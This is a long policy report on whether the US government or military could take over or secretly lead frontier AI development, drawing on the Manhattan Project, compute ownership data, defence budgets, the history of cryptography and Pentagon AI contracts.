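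Governments had far more control over the material for a bomb than they have over the ingredients of AI. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, and anyone who obtained ore still had to build separation plants or reactors. But Ord thinks nobody could have kept control of uranium for long, because low-grade ore is plentiful. A trained AI model is even easier to spread. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that models are software, which companies have a commercial reason to make widely available. Advanced chips are more like uranium, though companies own most of them.

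Only governments would have bought the uranium bomb, although Fermi and Szilard's reactor might have driven ships or produced electricity. The market for AI is mostly civilian, and the Pentagon is one large customer among many. In Ding and Dafoe's terms, the bomb resembles Russia's submarines, which a state could build well without a broad civilian industry, while AI resembles electricity. A secret weapons programme may therefore be a poor guide to how armies will acquire a technology that offices and hospitals also want.

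AI Frontiers adds that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes its position in the world. The strategic value of AI increases by degrees, so being first to a particular model may be worth much less than being first to the bomb. This objection would be much weaker if one AI system could quickly improve itself far beyond its rivals.

The bomb may still be a useful guide to secrecy, because ideas leaked despite extreme precautions. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, gave Soviet intelligence a summary of the MAUD report at about the time American scientists saw its findings. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet programme, later had thousands of pages of stolen documents. Ord infers that the main ideas behind advanced AI would leak within about two months to two years, even from a laboratory as well guarded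 as Los Alamos. The estimate rests on one exceptionally successful spy network, which recruited people with communist sympathies, and Ord accepts that this may have been unusual. Even with the leaks, the Soviet Union did not test its first bomb until 1949, four years after the United States.

### What one case can establish

The Manhattan Project shows that a government can take control of a field from civilian scientists within months and keep a very large programme secret. Many of its workers found out what they had been making only when they heard radio reports about Hiroshima. But in 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that well-known physicists and chemists had stopped publishing, and guessed from this that the United States was working on a bomb. A similar silence would be harder to interpret in AI, because companies already withhold much of what they know for commercial reasons.

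The case does not show how often such takeovers happen or how long they take. Ord argues that a few individuals changed the bomb's timetable, perhaps by a year or more. Briggs let the American programme drift, Oliphant's visit helped to revive it, and Groves was an exceptionally fast administrator. With different people involved, civilians might have led the work for two years or five.

The bomb's timeline gives a poor forecast when applied directly to AI. Forty-two months from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ends in May 2026. By then the Pentagon had not taken over any frontier laboratory and was signing agreements to use companies' models. A different starting date would change the deadline, and the history of the bomb provides no basis for choosing one.

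The bomb is more informative as a comparison between countries, because all five major powers in the war attempted one. Germany's war office started a secret project in the spring of 1939, more than three years before the US Army took charge. In April 1942, three months before the Americans, German scientists also reached an important stage in reactor research by producing more neutrons than they put in. Yet they never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

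The German military was the first to take an interest in the atomic bomb, but that was not enough for it to succeed. A lack of money does not explain the failure, since Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. Ord puts more weight on the loss of scientists. Half the German nuclear physicists cited in the literature before 1933 emigrated, and some of them helped the British and American programmes. The Germans also mismeasured graphite, which left them dependent on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

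The five programmes were not independent tests, because the British helped the Americans and the Soviets spied on both. Four of the countries also saw fighting on their own territory or heavy bombing, while the American mainland was safe. Ord warns against relying too heavily on the bomb as a case study and suggests also studying radar, the space race, wartime codebreaking and the sequencing of the human genome. Radar suggests a different pattern, since the US government put millions of dollars into it while uranium research was getting a few hundred thousand.

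### Proposals for a "Manhattan Project" for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made such a project the first of its 32 recommendations. MeriTalk reported that it asked Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as humans at every kind of mental work. It also wanted the Pentagon to secure national priority for the effort, much as Groves had done for uranium. Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners that February and noted that politicians of both parties wanted to outcompete China but had little interest in regulating AI companies.

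The Trump administration adopted the language of the Manhattan Project more readily than it adopted the project as a model. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). An Energy Department social media post, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, declared AI the next Manhattan Project and promised that the United States would win.

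In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, which the White House compared to the Manhattan Project. CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*, citing a news agency report, gives its budget as $1 billion, half of it from Japan. The bomb cost about $30 billion in 2016 prices. Genesis involves 17 national laboratories, as well as companies and universities, in applying AI to fields such as fusion and biotechnology. It is not a military programme to build a frontier model instead of leaving that to companies.

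CAFE, a legal commentary site, objects that the Manhattan Project produced a government-owned bomb in a war that Congress had declared, while Genesis relies on private partners under commercial terms still to be settled. Tooze contrasts the scientists, soldiers and officials who ran the Manhattan Project with the leading figures in AI, who are businesspeople with large conflicts of interest. Tooze also finds it odd that the Trump administration invokes a model of state-funded science that it otherwise opposes.

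A Fortune article relayed by SoylentNews reports that in early 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it might be better for a government project to build AGI, but that this did not seem very likely on the current course. Katherine Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, was asked whether the company's contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon an AGI. She said no, because OpenAI controls which models it deploys. That control may have limits, since the Pentagon had just threatened Anthropic with a law that can compel companies to accept government contracts.

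By mid-2026 the debate had widened from a crash programme to include public ownership. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that both Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders were open to the government owning part of the AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction that nobody should leave to oligarchs. Partial ownership would not by itself put the Pentagon ahead, because a government can hold shares in a company without its army getting models early or deciding what the company builds.

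In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both government control and government ownership of AI. Thierer argues that people call for central management of every major new technology, always in the name of safety, security or sharing the wealth. That is a fair reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not settle whether AI is an exception. The atomic bomb is an awkward precedent for Thierer because central management produced it on time.

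Gibbons accepts that the nuclear comparison highlights the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president or the head of an AI company. But many people can misuse an AI model once a company releases it, while a nuclear weapon stays under government guard until a president decides to use it. A secret government project would address the danger of widespread misuse only if it also stopped companies from releasing comparable models.

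Other critics object to the race itself. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that wartime secrecy suppressed scientists' dissent and that the threat of a German bomb had largely passed before the American project was fully under way. The record supports much of this. Germany gave up on a rapid bomb programme in 1942, but the Allies feared a German bomb until 1944. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman to let Japan surrender on clear terms before any bombing. The petition never reached Truman, and Groves fired many of its signers.

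Ord still thinks the Allies' decision to race was reasonable given what they knew, because it would have been terrible for Hitler to have the only bomb. The case for racing on AI therefore depends on evidence about what China is doing, and critics of the 2024 proposal complained that the commission had offered very little.

As far as outsiders can tell, the US government had not started a project to build its own frontier model by early December 2026. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer is among its other leaders. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play, so its recommendation is due in early 2027.

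## Money, chips and staff, and whether a hidden military lead is possible

A government could have built a frontier model without announcing it. Training one takes chips, electricity, money and specialists, and outsiders can count some of these even if they never see the model. The counts mainly help judge who could lead in invention. They are much less useful for detecting discoveries that need almost no equipment, such as the advances in cryptography that signals-intelligence agencies have kept secret.

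### Who owns the computing power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares the machines that companies and governments own. The researchers found machines through automated Google searches for announcements and through the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers, then checked each one by hand. They included a machine if it was on a single campus, used chips suited to training AI, and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. The ownership figures cover 470 machines.

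Companies' share of total computing power rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in early 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The performance of the best public machines grew 1.9-fold a year, while that of the best company machines grew 2.7-fold. In March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan, had 22% of the performance of Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI. El Capitan cost about $600 million, while the hardware in Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion. The Energy Department, not the Pentagon, owns El Capitan and uses it mainly for work on nuclear weapons.

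The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Pilz and colleagues think it undercounts companies more than governments, because governments are usually more open about their machines. That is probably true of scientific machines, which governments like to publicise, but not of classified ones. The search found none of Apple's machines, so it could easily have missed one belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The ownership shares are therefore good evidence about announced machines but very weak evidence about secret ones. They also don't show who uses the machines, since a government can rent computing power from a company.

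Epoch AI has since replaced this dataset with one based on identifying buildings. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts search satellite images for large outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count the fans on the cooling units to estimate how much heat a site can shed, and use that to estimate its power and number of chips. They also read local building permits and company statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on such documents. Images are also better for finding secret sites, because they do not rely on the owner disclosing anything.

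On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its new database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true figure could be between 30% and 79%. Companies own the five largest sites in the database by power. The largest is Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic and has 1,037 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Colossus 2, owned by xAI's successor SpaceXAI, has the most computing capacity, equal to 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

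### Defence budgets and company spending

The Pentagon first gave AI and autonomy their own budget line in its request for the 2026 financial year, asking for $13.4 billion. According to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025), $9.4 billion of this was for aerial drones, $1.7 billion for autonomous vessels and $734 million for underwater systems. Unmanned vehicles therefore accounted for almost nine-tenths of the combined AI and autonomy request.

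The request for 2027 was much larger. MeriTalk reports $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, which includes the Maven Smart System and $46 billion for computing infrastructure over several years. The Pentagon also asked for $53.6 billion for what it calls "drone dominance". Of that, the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) assigns $14.4 billion to defences against drones, $13.5 billion to supply networks and only $4.5 billion to the software that lets autonomous machines work together.

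Congress had not approved any of this when the Pentagon published the request in April 2026. According to DefenseScoop (2026), $350 billion of the defence budget, including the money for drones and AI infrastructure, depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports a $4.2 billion line for the infrastructure in the procurement budget, which had no funding in either of the two previous years. The rest of the $46 billion is presumably in research and other accounts.

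Company spending is far larger. In February 2026 Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, forecast $175 billion to $185 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which rents nearly all its computing power, committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026. That is more than the Pentagon wanted for its AI infrastructure over several years.

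| Who | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2026 request | $13.4 billion | AI and autonomy, mostly unmanned vehicles |
| Pentagon, 2027 request | $58.5 billion | AI and joint command and control, including $46 billion for infrastructure over several years |
| Pentagon, 2027 request | $53.6 billion | Drones, defences against them, supplies and training |
| OpenAI, 2026 commitment | About $50 billion | Computing power, nearly all rented |
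| Alphabet, 2026 forecast | $175 billion to $185 billion | All capital spending |
| Amazon, 2026 forecast | About $200 billion | All capital spending, including warehouses |

The sums in the table overlap, because OpenAI's rent partly pays for data centres that other companies build. The companies' spending may be hard to sustain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of the five largest cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

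In its 2027 budget request, the Pentagon called its current clusters of AI chips "fragmented" and "disconnected", and said it had bought them ad hoc. It had a reason to make things look bad because it was asking for money, and the officials who wrote the request may not have known about every classified programme. But the description makes it unlikely that the department as a whole has a large shared machine for training AI.

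Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so $46 billion would buy about 1.2 gigawatts, slightly more than Amazon has at New Carlisle. But the Pentagon wants to spread this capacity across several places, including regional centres near its commands abroad and containers of chips that troops can move. The power capacity of the largest single site has also doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so a site that matched New Carlisle would probably not be among the largest by the time it opened.

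The Energy Department, which runs Trump's Genesis Mission, is the other large source of government-owned computing. A month before Trump ordered the mission, the department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. A Blackwell chip does a little more than twice the work of an H100, so Solstice would have about a fifth of the capacity of Colossus 2. That is plenty for scientific models and would have been enough to train a frontier model in 2025.

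A government that spent much more could train larger models. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated what the United States could train if it spent the same share of national income on AI as it did on the space programme at its peak. That share was about 0.8%, which would now be $244 billion a year. They multiplied three years of spending by the number of calculations a dollar's worth of chips can perform, adjusting for yearly chip improvements, other costs and idle time. By their estimate, such a project could carry out a training run by the end of 2027 with about 10,000 times as much computation as was used to train GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023.

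Much of that gain would come from pooling chips that companies would have bought anyway. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would make the largest project four to five times bigger. Private investment has also grown since they wrote. Epoch AI estimates that US investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of national income in early 2026, well above the share that went to the space programme, though it is split among many companies. The government's main contribution would therefore be to combine the chips, which would be hard to do without the companies that own them noticing.

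### Training one frontier model in secret

A secret project would have to be smaller than that. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is a convenient test case because outsiders know an unusual amount about its training. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100 chip-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the number of chips at about 100,000, which implies a run of about 100 days at an average of 126 megawatts. These estimates depend partly on an assumption about how much xAI scaled up from Grok 3. Frontier training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so one in late 2026 could be five to ten times larger than Grok 4's.

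The Pentagon could easily have paid for the run, which would have cost about 0.05% of the $1.01 trillion it requested for 2026. It could also have hidden the payment, because Congress gives the US intelligence agencies more than $100 billion a year and publishes little beyond the totals. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", enough for nearly five such runs, and the details are classified.

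But the final training run is only a small part of what a laboratory spends. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments, and that research took about half of all its computing in 2025. If research takes the same share in 2026, a secret programme that matched OpenAI's research would need about $25 billion a year for computing alone. That is perhaps a quarter of the intelligence budget, and the other agencies competing for that money would notice.

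An agency could probably have obtained 100,000 chips without the public finding out. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped about two million H100s in 2024, so the order would have been about 5% of that year's supply. They also cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips that year. If smugglers can move that many despite the US government's opposition, the government could presumably do so with the manufacturer's help. Nvidia and some of its suppliers would know about the order, though. Hiding the million or more chips needed to match Colossus 2 would be much harder.

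Epoch AI's analysts admit they can miss sites below 100 megawatts. They also have trouble with Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. An agency could therefore have split a training run like Grok 4's between two or three modest sites. Some companies have already trained models across several sites, so splitting the run might not have been a serious obstacle.

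A site of nearly a gigawatt would be hard to hide because its cooling equipment is visible from space and building it takes thousands of workers, whom an agency would have to vet. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025. Even China has not managed to hide sites far smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of Colossus 2.

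It is easier to hide what a building is for. The NSA has a data centre in Utah with about 65 megawatts of power. Journalists reported its location and approximate cost before it opened in the mid-2010s, but outsiders still know little about the work done there. An agency could hide its activity better by renting part of a company's data centre, since Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using a site. But the company would then know roughly how much computing power the agency had, and could use just as much for its own work.

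Hiring specialists may be the hardest part of building a hidden lead. The team need not be enormous. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 contributors, but the main technical report on DeepSeek's V3 model, published in 2024, lists only about 200. The NSA already employs many mathematicians, but the ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025. That year, Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. An agency could get round the limit by paying a contractor to hire people. Former colleagues would still notice if dozens of well-known researchers left for jobs they could not discuss, although a team of unknown graduates might escape attention.

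So an agency could perhaps have trained something like Grok 4 in secret in 2025. It is much less likely that one has secretly kept up since then, because that would have required more experiments, buildings and staff.

### How cryptographers kept their lead

The better argument for a hidden lead is that a military could get ahead without a hidden data centre. In the 1970s, government cryptographers were years ahead of universities with very little equipment, and the public did not find out for decades.

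Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and delivering keys was a large and expensive job for armed forces. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, showed that sharing a secret key was unnecessary in principle. The receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep another secret for unlocking them, though Ellis had no practical way of doing it.

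In 1973 Clifford Cocks, aged 22 and about two months into a job at GCHQ, worked out a method of public-key encryption in an evening. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the original primes, and nobody knew a fast way to recover them. The next year a colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key over a line that others could overhear.

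Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, along with a method much like Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA, which is nearly the same as Cocks's system. GCHQ had been about six years ahead on the idea and four on RSA, but it did not disclose its work publicly until December 1997.

GCHQ was the first to invent public-key cryptography, but the method was slow on the computers of the time, and the agency did little with it. Academics and companies later made it the basis of secure online shopping and banking.

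The American case concerns codebreaking. In the mid-1970s IBM, with advice from the NSA, designed a cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. The cipher scrambles data using a set of fixed tables, and IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the tables. Many people suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness.

Around 1990 Shamir and Eli Biham, both then working in Israel, published a technique called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. If some differences appear in the output more often than they would by chance, they reveal information about the key. The technique was very effective against several ciphers, but the Data Encryption Standard resisted it surprisingly well, and even small changes to its tables would have made it much weaker.

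Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained why in a 1994 article. IBM's team had known about the technique by 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret. Publishing them would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. The NSA stayed ahead of universities for about 16 years, but IBM also knew about the technique for most of that time.

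Secret leads in cryptography were easy to keep. A few people could make a discovery with pencil and paper and check it themselves, without ordering parts or hiring builders. Reading someone else's messages does not damage the cipher, so the victim may never know. Few people outside government worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, and government agencies could read everything that universities published while publishing almost nothing themselves.

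The agencies' advantage seems to have shrunk as more outsiders joined the field. In 1995 the NSA changed SHA, a standard method for fingerprinting files, and said only that it was correcting a flaw. Three years later, two French researchers published an attack on the original version. The agencies were not ahead everywhere, either. In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published another way of attacking the Data Encryption Standard, and its designers appear to have taken no special precautions against it.

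Documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 support the same conclusion. They describe a programme, costing about $250 million a year, to insert weaknesses into commercial products. An agency that could break the underlying mathematics of encryption would have had less need for it. But Snowden may not have had access to the NSA's most closely guarded work on codes.

As in cryptography, a better method for training AI could fit on a page, and an agency could secretly apply it to an open-weight model. Cocks could check the mathematics by hand, but AI researchers usually have to train and compare models to find out whether a method works, which is why experiments use so much of OpenAI's computing power. A small secret team is therefore more likely to lead in a narrow system trained on classified data, such as sonar recordings or missile-launch data, than in general-purpose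 models.

### The discoveries of December 2026

By 2026 AI companies were making discoveries in cryptography themselves. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

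OpenAI and Anthropic reported more serious findings on 5 December. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

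Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*, relaying a Reuters report, says that earlier that week the NSA had publicly described the companies' discoveries as a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. On 2 December the government had called for a faster move to the newer standards. OpenAI and Anthropic brought their move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

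This is strong evidence that civilian laboratories can now make original discoveries in a field where signals-intelligence agencies were once far ahead. The companies used models that nobody outside could buy, so they also led in access. Since two rivals found weaknesses separately within months, other laboratories with similar models could probably do the same. An agency would struggle to keep such a discovery to itself for 16 years under those conditions.

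The companies are cooperating with the government much as IBM did in the 1970s. They are withholding their methods and have not said exactly when they made the discoveries. But they announced within months that the weaknesses existed, while IBM waited about 20 years to explain its tables.

None of this establishes whether the NSA or GCHQ already knew about the weaknesses. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP story, cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. An agency taken by surprise might make that request to gain time for repairs, but so might one that had used the weaknesses for years and feared that the companies would find more. The call for faster upgrades is equally hard to interpret, because once two companies knew, the NSA would have had to protect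 American systems whether or not it had already known.

Britain's cybersecurity agency, which is part of GCHQ, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. It may have been new to GCHQ or only to the public. GCHQ has kept quiet about such matters before, as in 1977, when Rivest, Shamir and Adleman announced a system that Cocks had already found.

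Outsiders have tried before to guess what the NSA knows from its behaviour. In August 2015 the agency unexpectedly announced that it would move to cryptography that resists quantum computers, and advised organisations that had not yet adopted its recommended methods to save their money for the change. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes considered several explanations in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015), including a secret advance in breaking existing systems, but could not confirm any of them. The public learned about Cocks's work after 24 years and about the secret behind the Data Encryption Standard after about 20. On a similar timetable, what the NSA knows in 2026 would become public in the late 2040s.

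## US contract records and who builds the military's models

The Pentagon's dealings with AI companies are easier to follow than the NSA's work in mathematics, because officials announce many of the contracts and journalists can sue for copies. The records mostly help show who leads in invention and in access. They show that the Pentagon paid companies to adapt models they had already built for other customers.

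### How a need becomes a contract

A purchase begins when part of the Pentagon states a need. Officials used to need detailed requirements before they could buy, under a system that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has abolished. Now they can describe a problem and let companies propose solutions. In January 2026, for example, two Pentagon offices opened a $100 million contest for technology that directs drone swarms according to a commander's orders. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, describes one successful entry that planned to use an OpenAI model to translate spoken commands for the drones.

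The call for proposals is often a "commercial solutions opening". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) likens it to *Shark Tank*, the television programme where entrepreneurs pitch to investors. Companies send short papers, slides or videos, and officials judge the ideas on their merits, without a formal list of criteria, and can pick several winners.

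The Pentagon then negotiates an "other transaction" agreement with each winner for a prototype. NASA first used such agreements in the 1950s, and Congress let the Pentagon try them in 1989 to attract universities and others that seldom did military work. The two sides can negotiate almost every term, including who owns the resulting software.

Even with a signed agreement, a model can run on a secret network only if the cloud system hosting it has security approval at the right Impact Level, a Defense Information Systems Agency grading, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

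The Pentagon can order production if the prototype works, but the project ends if it fails or nobody has budgeted for the next stage. The defence authorisation act for 2016 made production much easier to reach by letting a successful prototype move into production without another competition, provided the first round was competitive. Lauren Dailey, a procurement specialist at the Defense Innovation Unit, spotted the passage, which is fewer than 150 words long, and the unit built its buying method around it.

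Under ordinary rules, companies submit formal bids, officials score them against published criteria, and losing bidders can protest. If a large contract has too little competition, the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 may require the supplier to certify its costs.

| | Ordinary contract | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Formal bids, detailed accounting and protests can take years | The Defense Innovation Unit aims to sign within months |
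| Competition | The law generally requires it, with exceptions | Competition law does not apply, and one round of pitches can lead all the way to production |
| Public oversight | Appears on USAspending.gov, and some suppliers must certify their costs | No certified costs, and Congress gets a yearly list that the public cannot see |

The gap in competition between the AI agreements and ordinary contracts is narrower in practice than on paper. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced three of its frontier-model agreements on the same day as a $172 million Air Force order to BAE Systems under ordinary rules. Officials called the BAE order competitive, although they had received only one offer. The public could see that number, but the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) gives none for the AI agreements.

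Spending through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to figures that Toh and Ayoub take from the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. Only about $2.2 billion of the 2024 total was for production after a prototype, but many prototypes were still under way, so this doesn't mean that most failed. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department could not say how many of these agreements it had, what they were worth or which had reached production. The Government Accountability Office still found the data poor in September 2025.

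### The 2025 agreements and the money behind them

OpenAI signed a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million with the CDAO in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI signed agreements with the same ceiling in July. The total would reach $800 million only if the Pentagon took up every option, and Breaking Defense noted in *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* that this was not guaranteed.

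The Pentagon committed far less at the start. Its July notice lists $1,999,998 as obligated, or legally committed, to each of the three companies (xAI evidently signed through a firm called AIQ Phase LLC). OpenAI had received the same commitment in June. The four commitments total just under $8 million, or 1% of the combined ceiling.

HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal entry for OpenAI's agreement, still showed $2.0 million obligated on 31 March 2026. By then officials had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) shows that the work had nonetheless grown. It draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. They include new deliverables, whose descriptions the government blacked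 out, and a February 2026 amendment under which OpenAI engineers would work inside military commands. The Pentagon may have paid for the added work through another agreement, or the entry may be incomplete.

OpenAI had other military income. In October 2025, US Cyber Command signed a $3.5 million agreement with the company for training on an AI platform. HigherGov lists the whole sum as obligated, which is more than the public record shows for OpenAI's better-known deal. The entry for Anthropic's prototype agreement also shows $2.0 million, but it dates from August 2025, a month after signing, so we can infer little from it about what followed.

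These amounts are tiny for the companies that make frontier models. OpenAI reported annualised revenue of $10 billion in June 2025. The full $200 million, if spent in a single year, would have been 2% of that, and the recorded commitment was 0.02%. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was on track for at least $18 billion in revenue that year. Its ceiling is about 1% of that figure, and its recorded commitment is about 0.011%. Google's ceiling equals roughly ten hours of its parent company's forecast capital spending for 2026.

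Contracts were also usually small before the frontier-model agreements. Fortune (2024) counted about $670 million in Pentagon AI contracts with some 323 companies in the two years after ChatGPT's release, an average of about $2 million each. Dailey said in 2021 that in Silicon Valley the Pentagon was "not even an important minority buyer". A customer that small cannot expect its orders to determine what a laboratory builds next, though a government has other ways to apply pressure.

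The military matters much more to some other technology companies. Toh and Ayoub calculate that Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, earned $903 million from defence contracts in the 2025 financial year, more than a hundred times the initial commitments to the four model makers combined. SpaceX, which has since absorbed xAI, was among the 40 largest government contractors by defence revenue, mainly because of its satellites. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found more than $5.8 billion earmarked in one year for nine companies with a stake in military AI, but this covers all their Pentagon work. Lockheed Martin took $76 billion, far more than Palantir. So most of the money in the public record goes to firms that build systems around AI models or make ships and aircraft, and very little goes directly to the makers of the models.

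The contract documents are better evidence of who leads in invention than the contract values. All four companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and how they expected the technology to develop. They would also forecast the risks of future models so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". In return, they could receive military test data and briefings on operations, threats and plans for adopting AI. The Pentagon's central AI office (CDAO) would have little need for these forecasts if it had a better next-generation model of its own. A more secretive agency might have one without telling the CDAO, but the documents contain no sign of it.

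The companies also do much of the military adaptation. Anthropic offered versions of its models called Claude Gov to the Pentagon, and the contracts refer to refining frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The military contributes problems, users and data, including classified data that a company cannot easily get elsewhere, but the companies build the models.

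### Eight companies on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, at Impact Levels 6 and 7. It named SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services in the morning and added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, 2026), which is why some accounts count only seven.

The May announcement is weaker evidence of purchases than the 2025 notices. The War Department's press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives no sums, dates or contract numbers. According to the Miami Herald, a Pentagon official told reporters that some of the companies had active contracts while others had only agreed to sign one later.

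The release calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", a label that fits some of them only loosely. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are better known for renting out computing power, and Nvidia for chips. Reflection had not publicly released any model when the Pentagon chose it. In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked what criteria Reflection had met. She also asked whether officials had been in contact about the award with the president's son Donald Trump Jr., a partner in an investment firm that backs the company. Her questions are not evidence of favouritism, but a public record of the competing offers and the reasons for the choice would make them easier to answer.

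Warren also wanted the full terms of all eight agreements, and complained that the Pentagon had ignored earlier requests from Congress. The release says only that the military may put the systems to "lawful operational use". At least one agreement seems to go further and call for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, according to a person familiar with it whose account appeared in The Commercial Dispatch. Similar limits were at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was not among the eight companies.

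### The case for collaborative contracts

Bowne's legal thesis, finished in 2023 and reissued in 2025, makes the fullest argument for buying AI this way. Bowne surveyed decision-makers at AI companies of many sizes, some with military experience and some without, then interviewed a sample of them about the reasons for their views. Bowne concluded that the companies found the Pentagon attractive as a customer, contrary to what many people assumed, and that its contract law and buying procedures were among the biggest obstacles.

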